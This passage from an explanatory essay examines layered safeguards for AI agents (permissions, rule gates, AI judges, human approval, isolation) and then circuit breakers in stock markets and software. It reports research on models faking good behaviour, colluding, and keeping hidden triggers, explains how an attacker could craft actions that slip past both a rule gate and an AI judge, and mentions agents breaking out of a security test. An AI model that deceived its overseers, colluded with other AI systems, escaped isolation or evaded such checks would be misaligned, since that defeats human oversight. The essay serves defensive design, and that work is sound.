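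Permissions can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent with broad access to finance and email, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this pattern a *confused deputy*. Tighter permissions would have kept the attacker away from the contracts. But a purchasing agent must be able to pay suppliers, so a convincing forged invoice would still get past this layer, and the firm would need an action gate or an accountant to catch it.

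### Dung and Mai's argument about shared failures

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that developers may be overestimating how much protection they get from combining safety techniques. Their argument has three premises:

1. No single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so developers need several.
2. Several techniques help only to the extent that they fail in different conditions.
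3. Many of the leading techniques fail in the same conditions.

If all three are true, the risk is higher than the number of techniques suggests. Dung and Mai also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

As evidence for the first premise, they note that people still find ways to persuade models to act against their safety training, and that in a 2024 experiment standard training methods failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. The second premise rests on the arithmetic of layers described earlier. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, they all fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when they always fail together.

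The third premise is the contentious one. Dung and Mai take seven techniques for *alignment*, which here means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and consider each under seven conditions that might defeat it:

- Safety costs so much that developers skip it.
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
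- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, turns into general misbehaviour.
- Checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Models generalise badly from safety training to new situations.

| Technique | The idea | Conditions that may defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | 5 |
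| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act | 1, and 2 unclear |
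| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train on the combined results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the techniques developers can adopt most cheaply, and all three share five of the seven failure conditions. Bad generalisation may defeat every technique except Scientist AI. It is the only failure condition that debate and representation engineering share, so Dung and Mai suggest research on combining those two.

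Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual. They call it exploratory, and they measured no failure rates. They count a condition against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two techniques can share a condition and still rarely fail together. Some entries in their table are also debatable. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as unaffected by deception and collusion, but they accept in the text that it may be prone to both.

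Dung and Mai's analysis deliberately excludes monitoring and other controls that reduce harm from a badly aligned model. They consider those controls promising because such controls work so differently from the seven techniques they analyse. Most of the seven are ways of producing the first layer in the table above, safety training, so a developer who uses both human and AI feedback should probably count them as one layer.

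A few of the conditions also apply to other layers. An AI model that checks an agent's actions could collude with the agent, and a human reviewer helps little if checking a plan is as hard as making it. But if the agent lacks permission for an action, the action is blocked however badly the model has generalised. The second premise therefore applies unchanged to deployed safeguards, but the third has to be tested for each pair of layers.

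### Yang's test of action gates

Yang (2026) ran such a test on action gates in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. There are two common kinds of gate. A *rule gate* compares the proposed action with fixed patterns, such as the text of a command that deletes a database. An *AI judge* is a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict.

Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions. One was a rule gate with 174 patterns, and the other four were judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each gate could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it to a person. According to the labels, 560 of the actions should be blocked. Yang counted a miss when a gate allowed one of these, with or without a warning.

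| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gate and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The same judge appears in both rows, and it missed 59 dangerous actions. The rule gate also missed 7 of those (12 per cent), close to its usual rate, while the second judge missed 29 (49 per cent), nearly five times its usual rate.

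Yang turns these results into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed rate of joint misses, if each of them missed as often as the real layers do on average. For a pair, the formula is:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the square root of the product of the two layers' separate miss rates. The value of n is 2 if the layers are independent, and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always fail together.

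For the rule gate and the judge, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119. Their joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. Adding the second judge to the first therefore provides roughly a third of an extra layer.

These pairs are fairly typical. Each pairing of the rule gate with a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1 layers, and each pair of judges as 1.2 to 1.6. All four judges together counted as about 1.8. Adding a judge from another company did not help much either. This fifth judge, from DeepSeek, shared misses with the other four about as strongly as the three Anthropic judges did with one another.

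A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a panel. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rule gate, which cut the gate's own misses by at least a fifth. But when Yang combined the extended gate with panels of three judges, it caught no more of the panels' misses than the original gate, because the judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new patterns caught. Yang could not settle why judges miss the same things. Some actions are hard for every judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict, but the estimated share of the overlap in their misses due to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

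These figures may not hold for other systems. The study is a preprint by a single author, who also developed the rule gate and whose project supplied the three collections of actions. One collection was used to tune the rules, and the project added missing rules after seeing another. On the third, which covered cloud and infrastructure work that the rules did not target, the gate missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9 per cent. Independent errors help little at that miss rate, because the gate would still let through about half of the dangerous actions that the other check missed.

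Yang also ran the gates on another team's collection of risky commands. Every gate missed most of them, and when a rule gate was paired with a judge, their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. In the main results, the count of seven joint misses is small, and Yang's formal tests did not establish that the rule gate and the judges are independent. The contrast between the two kinds of pair is better supported, because it reappeared when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions.

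The most serious limit of Yang's results is that nobody was trying to defeat the gates, so they provide very little evidence of how the pair would do against a determined attacker. An attacker who knows the rule gate's patterns can write an action that matches none of them and include text to mislead the judge, so that both gates fail together. The results do support pairing a rule gate with a judge rather than using two judges, and testing the pair on the firm's own actions.

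### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap on a much larger scale. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

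Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, newer judges will each miss less, but combining them will help less.

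Kim's 60 per cent describes how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often two gates fail together. A gate that can only allow or block has just one way to miss, so the figure is more relevant to majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models, which got 84.3 per cent of the benchmark's questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a wrong answer too often won the vote.

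A firm with several judges can avoid that problem by letting any one of them block an action. This doesn't work for a legal question, because nobody knows in advance which dissenter is right, but for many actions, wrongly blocking one is safer than wrongly allowing it. The drawback is more false alarms. In one of Yang's runs, a judge missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions but flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones. An accountant who had to review all such false alarms would spend much of the day approving legitimate payments.

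### Human approval

In Yang's data, the share of dangerous actions missed can also depend heavily on the human reviewer. The OpenAI judge allowed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred another 47 to a person. Together, the judge and reviewer miss 1.4 per cent if the reviewer rejects all 47, 5.6 per cent if the reviewer approves half, and 9.8 per cent if the reviewer approves all of them, which is about the same as an ordinary judge alone. Yang's study had no human reviewers, and five of its conclusions depended on whether a referral counted as a catch.

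A reviewer can fail for the same reason as the AI under review. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a checker can be independent only in relation to another checker. The usual engineering standard for independent checking requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet that standard and still license the same language model, with the same blind spots. A person who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is not independent of the model either, because the verdict influences what the person looks for.

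This makes the invoice agent's approval screen important. Suppose it shows a proposed payment with the agent's note that the account number matches the supplier's records. An accountant in a hurry may accept the note without opening the records. A better screen would show the invoice and the supplier's account details side by side, and reveal the agent's conclusion only after the accountant has made a decision. This takes longer, and the firm may have time for it only with large or unusual payments.

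Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of how well they are reviewing. In an older controlled study that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study did not measure how often people approve an agent's bad proposals, and that rate probably depends on the task, the review interface and the number of proposals waiting.

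The firm can measure how independent a checker is of the AI. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the AI's own errors by the rate at which the same checker misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If an accountant misses 30 per cent of the agent's bad payments but only 10 per cent of bad payments planted by a colleague, the ratio is 3, and the accountant has particular trouble with the errors the approval step is meant to catch.

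Some tasks don't need human approval at each step. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems that were allowed no human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. Ghanem suggests deciding case by case whether to require approval, based on how serious and reversible an action is, how quickly someone must act, how easily a machine can verify the result, and whether an attacker is likely to interfere. By most of these criteria, a software patch that developers can test and withdraw is a good candidate for skipping approval, while an overseas bank transfer is a poor one.

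The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They single out system resets, the deletion of critical records and outgoing network connections. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead, which would have stopped the update agent.

### Isolation and reversibility

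The last two layers, isolation and reversibility, do not depend on a judge or an accountant noticing a bad action. Isolation restricts which systems the agent can reach, so a mistake by the invoice agent can't spread to payroll. Reversibility gives people time to repair the damage. The firm could hold each new supplier's first payment for a day, let the agent draft emails without sending them, and keep old versions of any record the agent changes.

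They can still fail together with the other layers if the designer is careless. Backups don't protect the data if the agent has permission to delete them, because one bad command can then destroy both the records and the copies. For much the same reason, the agencies recommend keeping agents in separate areas of the network without permission to write to the logs. Isolation can also fail outright, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR. A rollback also can't make a password or a medical file secret again once a stranger has read it.

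NSA (2026) and CISA (2026), the two US agencies among the six, announced the guide on 30 April and 1 May. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now, and extend their access gradually. They end the guide by advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

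This expert advice rests mainly on scenarios, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. Some of it looks optimistic given Yang's results. The guide recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If the agents are all language models, the extra approvals may add little, and a firm would probably do better to spend the money on a good set of rules.

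Ranking containment above efficiency is easier to defend. Most of the upper layers depend on correctly judging an action that may be new, disguised or one of thousands that day, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that several judges can be wrong at once. A one-day hold on payments works equally well whatever the reason for the mistake, provided that someone checks the account before the day ends, but it also makes suppliers wait. The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

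## Circuit breakers in markets and software

A circuit breaker interrupts nothing until it trips, unlike a one-day hold on payments, which delays every payment, including honest ones. The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, what to interrupt, and how to restart the process. Stock exchanges and software engineers both took the name from the electrical switch but made different choices.

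| | Household breaker | US market-wide halt | Typical software breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Electric current | Fall in a share index since the previous day's close | Failed calls to another service |
| Threshold | For example, 16 amps for long enough to overheat the wires | 7, 13 and 20 per cent | For example, five failures in a row |
| Interrupts | One circuit in the house | Trading in all US shares and share options | Further calls to that service |
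| Reset | A person flips the switch | An auction after 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20 per cent fall | A trial call after a short wait |

Two 3-kilowatt heaters on a 230-volt circuit draw about 26 amps. If the circuit has a 16-amp breaker, that current heats a metal strip inside the breaker, which bends and opens the switch within minutes. A short circuit can draw hundreds of amps, so the breaker also contains an electromagnet that opens the switch in about a hundredth of a second. Whether the breaker trips depends on both the size of the current and how long it lasts, so a motor can draw a brief surge when it starts. The breaker cuts off only its own circuit, which stays off until someone resets the breaker, ideally after unplugging a heater.

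A fuse does the same job by melting, so it works once and then needs replacing. A rate limit caps how much can pass in a given time but never stops the flow, so if a bank allows ten transfers an hour, a thief can keep making them at that rate all night. A manual stop requires somebody to notice the trouble, decide to act and reach the button. A breaker is faster than a person, but it responds only to the quantity it measures, and that quantity may be a poor sign of trouble.

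### From the 1987 crash to the 7 per cent rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force concluded that the market could absorb only so much selling, and that the resulting disorder had itself interrupted trading. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and several trading firms, quotes the task force's warning against relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Planned halts would at least be orderly, and would give brokers time to reach their clients and investors time to find out what was going on before they traded again.

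| Approved | Thresholds | Size of fall at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow | 12% and 19% |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | The same |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies | The same |

The early thresholds were set in index points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger them. They first tripped on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m. That was a fall of only 4.5 per cent, but it stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen 4.5 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and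 they saw little sign that buyers had run out. The general view afterwards was that the second threshold may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt, because it was so near and reaching it would end trading for the day.

The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon and rebounded within minutes. The lowest threshold was 10 per cent, so no circuit breaker tripped. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30. The index also did not show the largest falls. About 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but the rest fell further, and a few traded at one cent.

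One automatic stop did work that afternoon. At about 2:45, the exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, which are contracts tied to the index's later value, paused trading in them for five seconds after a rapid 5 per cent fall. The Dow began to recover at about the same time, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Regulators responded by adding breakers for single shares. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (Moise, 2023, *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*). Limit Up/Limit Down, which later replaced it, sets a band of permitted prices around each share's recent price and pauses trading if the price gets stuck at the edge. Regulators also ordered a combined record of trading across the exchanges.

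The exchanges also revised the market-wide rule. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

### The halts of March 2020

The new 7 per cent threshold halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after the market opened. Single-share pauses also affected over 28 per cent of shares listed on the two main US exchanges in March, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

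The exchanges promptly halted all of the more than 9,000 listed securities, but related futures kept trading because the futures exchange received no automatic signal. Its staff learned on a conference call that the threshold had tripped, and halted trading by hand about a minute later. Over the four days, about 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that were recorded after the halts began.

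The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. This evidence is limited because the halts fell on the most turbulent days, which might have become calmer anyway. The group also consisted largely of organisations that run the halts or trade on the exchanges.

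*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares how an affected group and a comparison group change over the same period. It found that prices became more volatile just after trading reopened and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Li and Yao judged the overall effect to be stabilising. The WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, also reported in 2022 that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts.

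The finance professor Hui Chen found no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market would probably have been fine without a halt.

### Selling before the door closes

Chen's larger objection is that the prospect of a halt can help cause the fall that triggers it. Traders who expect a halt soon may sell while they still can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

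In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. It tripped on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities abolished it. An advisory committee to the SEC later pointed to evidence that selling had intensified as prices neared the 7 per cent limit.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this happens. An investor holding shares during a halt can't sell them if bad news arrives. As a halt gets closer, investors become less willing to hold a large number of shares, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. This makes prices more volatile and therefore more likely to hit the threshold.

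A simple random walk roughly illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold, and its typical movement over the next hour (one standard deviation) is half a point. The chance that it touches the threshold within the hour is about 5 per cent. If fear of the halt doubles the typical movement to one point, the chance rises to about 32 per cent, even with no new information about any company.

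Chen and his co-authors tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile even without a breaker, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern the approaching halt caused. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is to share risk and how much is irrational speculation, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

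The exchanges disagree that the magnet effect operates at the present US thresholds. On each of the four days in March 2020, the index fell further after the 7 per cent halt and then stopped at a level unrelated to any threshold, with lows between 8.0 and 12.2 per cent. On 11 March it fell 6.07 per cent and turned back before reaching the first threshold. WFE's researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to trade. The SEC's advisers had suggested in 2016 returning the first threshold to 10 per cent, partly because of China's experience. The one adviser who also sat on the exchanges' working group no longer saw a reason for this after March 2020.

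That evidence covers five days, and we can infer little from the lows after a halt about what drove prices down before it. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found the wider dispute about breakers unresolved after nearly three decades of research. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers and some of the largest losses in 1987, but three countries in one crash can't show whether the breakers made any difference.

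The two sides agree more on how to design circuit breakers than on whether they have worked. Chen advises setting the threshold according to how much a market normally moves, so a volatile market needs a wider one. By that standard, China's 5 per cent was too tight. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, reach a related conclusion from a model in which investors sell early to get ahead of one another. It would be useful to halt those sales, but the authorities can't tell them from sales by investors who need the money. A tight threshold does more good than harm if a future shock is moderately likely, but if a shock is unlikely, it encourages early selling by limiting what investors can lose by selling too soon.

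South Korea's exchange has triggered its circuit breaker often lately. The breaker trips when an index has been down 8 per cent for a minute, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reported, and it stops trading for 20 minutes before a ten-minute auction. It tripped on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, which The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted as the eighth time. Reports differ by one, so the total is at least eight. The S&P 500, by comparison, fell 7 per cent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. On Chen's reasoning, 8 per cent may have become too tight for Seoul, though the frequent halts may also have been necessary.

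A halt could also depend on something other than the price. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt that depends on volatility has a weaker pull than one that depends on a price level. Chen would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. The drawback is that traders would find it harder to predict when the market will close, and regulators would have to define disorder precisely.

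### Knight Capital's missing switch

A circuit breaker on a market index isn't designed to detect a fault in one firm's software. The US broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because the system that sent its orders to the market had no automatic stop. This account comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

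In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a routine that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that routine on. The routine was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares and never retested the routine.

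When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. This left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the server ran.

Knight had a measurement and a threshold, but nothing connected the threshold to the order system. The threshold was a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, and on average the position grew by more than that every second. Senior staff could watch the account on a screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. A hard stop at $2 million might have tripped on an ordinary busy day, since the account also held other positions, but a stop at $200 million would still have tripped within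 about a minute and a half.

Staff had to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails that referred to the old routine, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old routine on those as well. If they had disconnected the servers first, that mistake would have lost no money. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under its rule on such controls.

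### The three states of a software breaker

The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the software version in his 2007 book *Release It!*. He was concerned with failures that spread from a service back to the programs that call it. In an extract published in *Cascading Failures* (Hunt, 2007), Nygard explains that this often happens through a shared pool of resources. Each request waiting for an answer that never comes occupies a connection or a worker until none are left.

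Suppose a web shop sends 100 requests a second to a payment service, which normally answers in 0.05 seconds. About five requests are waiting at any moment. The shop has 200 workers, each serving one customer at a time. If the payment service hangs and the shop waits indefinitely, all 200 workers are stuck within two seconds, and the shop can't even display a product page. The first step is to add a *timeout*, a limit on how long a worker waits. With a limit of one second, about 100 workers are stuck at any moment, so the shop can keep running, but half its workers are waiting for a service that isn't answering.

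A breaker in front of the payment service removes most of that waiting. It has three states, which Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, sets out with sample code. The names follow the electrical device, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

1. Closed: calls go through as usual. The breaker counts failures, and a success sets the count back to zero.
2. Open: the count has reached the threshold. Every call gets an immediate error, and the payment service receives nothing.
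3. Half-open: a set time has passed. The next call goes through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait starts again.

Fowler's sample uses a threshold of five failures and a wait of a tenth of a second. Suppose that one in a thousand of the shop's payment requests fails for some harmless reason. At 8.64 million requests a day, a threshold of two failures in a row would trip the breaker needlessly about nine times a day. Five in a row would happen by chance about once in 300,000 years, if the failures were independent. When the service hangs, the breaker still trips just over a second later.

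The same threshold is poor at detecting a partial fault. If one request in ten fails, five consecutive failures take about 18 minutes to occur on average. Fowler suggests that a more sophisticated breaker could use the failure rate instead and trip at, say, 50 per cent. It shouldn't trip at a much lower rate, because an open breaker rejects every request. Tripping at 10 per cent would cut off the nine customers in ten for whom the service still works. Some errors shouldn't count at all. If declined cards counted as failures, a few customers with expired cards could stop everyone from paying.

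With a ten-second wait, the struggling service would receive one request in that time instead of a thousand. The shop's customers might keep seeing errors for up to ten seconds after the service recovers, and a five-minute wait could prolong the errors by so much that it would be hard to justify. If the service still fails half the time, a single trial call has a one in two chance of succeeding and closing the breaker. Requiring three successes in a row reduces that chance to one in eight. Bringing the traffic back in steps also helps, because a service that has just restarted may not cope with 100 requests a second immediately.

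A software breaker can retry automatically because a failed trial call gives the shop only one error message, whereas a household breaker that kept switching itself back on could start a fire with each attempt. Fowler still wants staff to be able to trip and reset breakers by hand. He also wants every change of state logged, since a breaker that keeps tripping is often the first sign of deeper trouble. The program also needs something useful to do while the breaker is open, such as queuing card payments for later.

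### Retries, and overload that outlasts its cause

Programs often retry a failed call, which is sensible when the failure is brief. In a chain of services, the attempts multiply. Suppose a website calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, the payment service tries it four times before giving up. The order service then calls the payment service again, up to four attempts in total, and the website does the same with the order service. One customer's click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

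How bad this gets depends on how often the database fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts per click is:

(1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p)

At a failure rate of 50 per cent that is 2 attempts, at 90 per cent about 10, and at 99 per cent about 47. The extra load is small when few requests fail, but it grows sharply as the database nears total failure. If overload caused the failures, the retries add to it and cause more.

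This loop can continue after the original fault has gone. A trigger overloads the system, and the system's own behaviour then keeps it overloaded. Bronson and colleagues named this *metastable failure* in 2021, and Huang and colleagues studied it in real outages the following year.

A hypothetical server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Its clients wait one second for an answer and make up to four attempts. A fault freezes the server for ten seconds. When it resumes, thousands of requests are queued, nearly all of them from clients that have already timed out. The server processes them in order, producing answers that no client will receive, while the clients try again. Each new request is now sent four times, so 2,800 a second arrive and the queue keeps growing. The fault is over, but the server won't recover until the clients send fewer than 250 new requests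 a second, or an engineer clears the queue or turns off the retries.

If the same server had been receiving only 200 new requests a second, four attempts at each would have totalled 800 a second, and the server would have caught up by itself. Running close to capacity saves money, but it is a latent condition that a ten-second freeze can expose. A breaker in each client would help by stopping both new requests and retries while the server clears its backlog.

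### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed a similar pattern on 19 and 20 October 2025. The first fault lasted less than three hours, but customers had trouble for more than fourteen. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault began in the automatic system that maintains network addresses for the DynamoDB database service. One part of the system was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old set. Another part then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database in Amazon's northern Virginia region with no address. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

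One of the Amazon systems that depended on that database managed the physical servers and had to renew a lease on each one every few minutes. Many leases had run out during the fault. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited incoming work and restarted machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were restored by 5:28, three hours after the database.

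An automatic protection then made things worse. Amazon's load balancers spread incoming traffic over many machines and stop using any that fail a health check. New machines were coming into service before their network settings had reached them, so some checks failed although the equipment was healthy. The results kept flipping between pass and fail, which overloaded the checking system and delayed the checks. The delays triggered an automatic *failover*, a switch away from a zone that appears to have failed, which took working capacity out of service.

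Removing a healthy zone is harmful because the remaining zones have to carry its traffic. If three zones each run at 60 per cent of capacity, losing one pushes the other two to 90 per cent. Losing two would leave the last zone with 180 per cent of the traffic it can handle. Some of Amazon's customers got connection errors for this reason until 9:36, when engineers switched off the automatic failover and put the healthy machines back.

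The failover worked as designed, but failed checks no longer reliably indicated failed machines. Amazon said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover. This in effect limits the circuit breaker, and it is useful because it works even when nobody knows why the checks are wrong. If several zones really did fail at once, the limit would leave some broken machines in use, but traffic to those machines would have failed anyway.

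### Switches that hardly anyone has tried

Some engineers dislike software breakers because they give a system a second mode that it almost never uses. The shop may run for a year with its breaker closed. When the breaker opens, the shop runs its error-handling code under full load for the first time, when its staff have the least attention to spare. Knight's old routine, which went unused for years before it ran, is an extreme case.

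A smaller example from Amazon's outage is its customer support site, which moved to another region as planned. Engineers had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded with wrong answers, so the bypass never started and legitimate customers could not open support cases. Amazon has also said it will build tests for recovering its server-management system, because the many large-scale tests it had already run apparently did not cover recovery.

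For these reasons many engineers prefer protections that work the same way in normal operation and during failures. The simplest is to retry at only one point in the chain, which reduces the 64 attempts to 4. Another is a retry budget. If each of the three services may add retries worth at most 10 per cent of its normal requests, the load on the database can't rise above 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33 times normal, however badly the database performs. Clients can also wait for longer, random intervals between attempts so that they don't all return together. A server can keep its queue short and refuse work it can't finish in time. Amazon plans a similar limit on incoming work for its network systems, based on the length of the queue.

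None of these stops the shop's workers from waiting on a dead payment service, so the shop still needs timeouts. It can also limit how many workers payment requests occupy. If the limit is 50 of the 200, the other 150 can still serve product pages when the payment service hangs. A breaker adds less once the shop has both protections, and a small shop could reasonably do without one. A breaker is more useful when the failing service can recover only if it receives no requests.

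The remaining option is to keep the breaker and trip it on purpose. US exchanges take part in quarterly tests of the market-wide halt, and the working group recommended that more trading firms be required to take part. In 2019, while preparing for their first test of reopening after a 20 per cent fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning. No real market day had reached that threshold under the rule. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month the 7 per cent threshold first triggered a halt.

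## Stopping an AI system

AI researchers also use the term "circuit breaker" for something quite different from its meaning in markets and software. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues used it for a training method that alters a model's *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers that stand for what the model is processing. If those patterns begin to resemble the ones behind a harmful answer, the altered model produces nonsense instead of finishing the answer. This is a kind of safety training, so the operator has no threshold to set and nothing to reset. A breaker in the engineering sense sits outside the model and should work even if the training failed.

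### What to measure and what to interrupt

Money is the easiest thing to measure for the invoice agent, but the firm has to measure the total paid. If the only limit is £1,000 per payment, the agent can make 500 payments of £900 and lose £450,000. A daily limit of £20,000 would trip at the 23rd payment.

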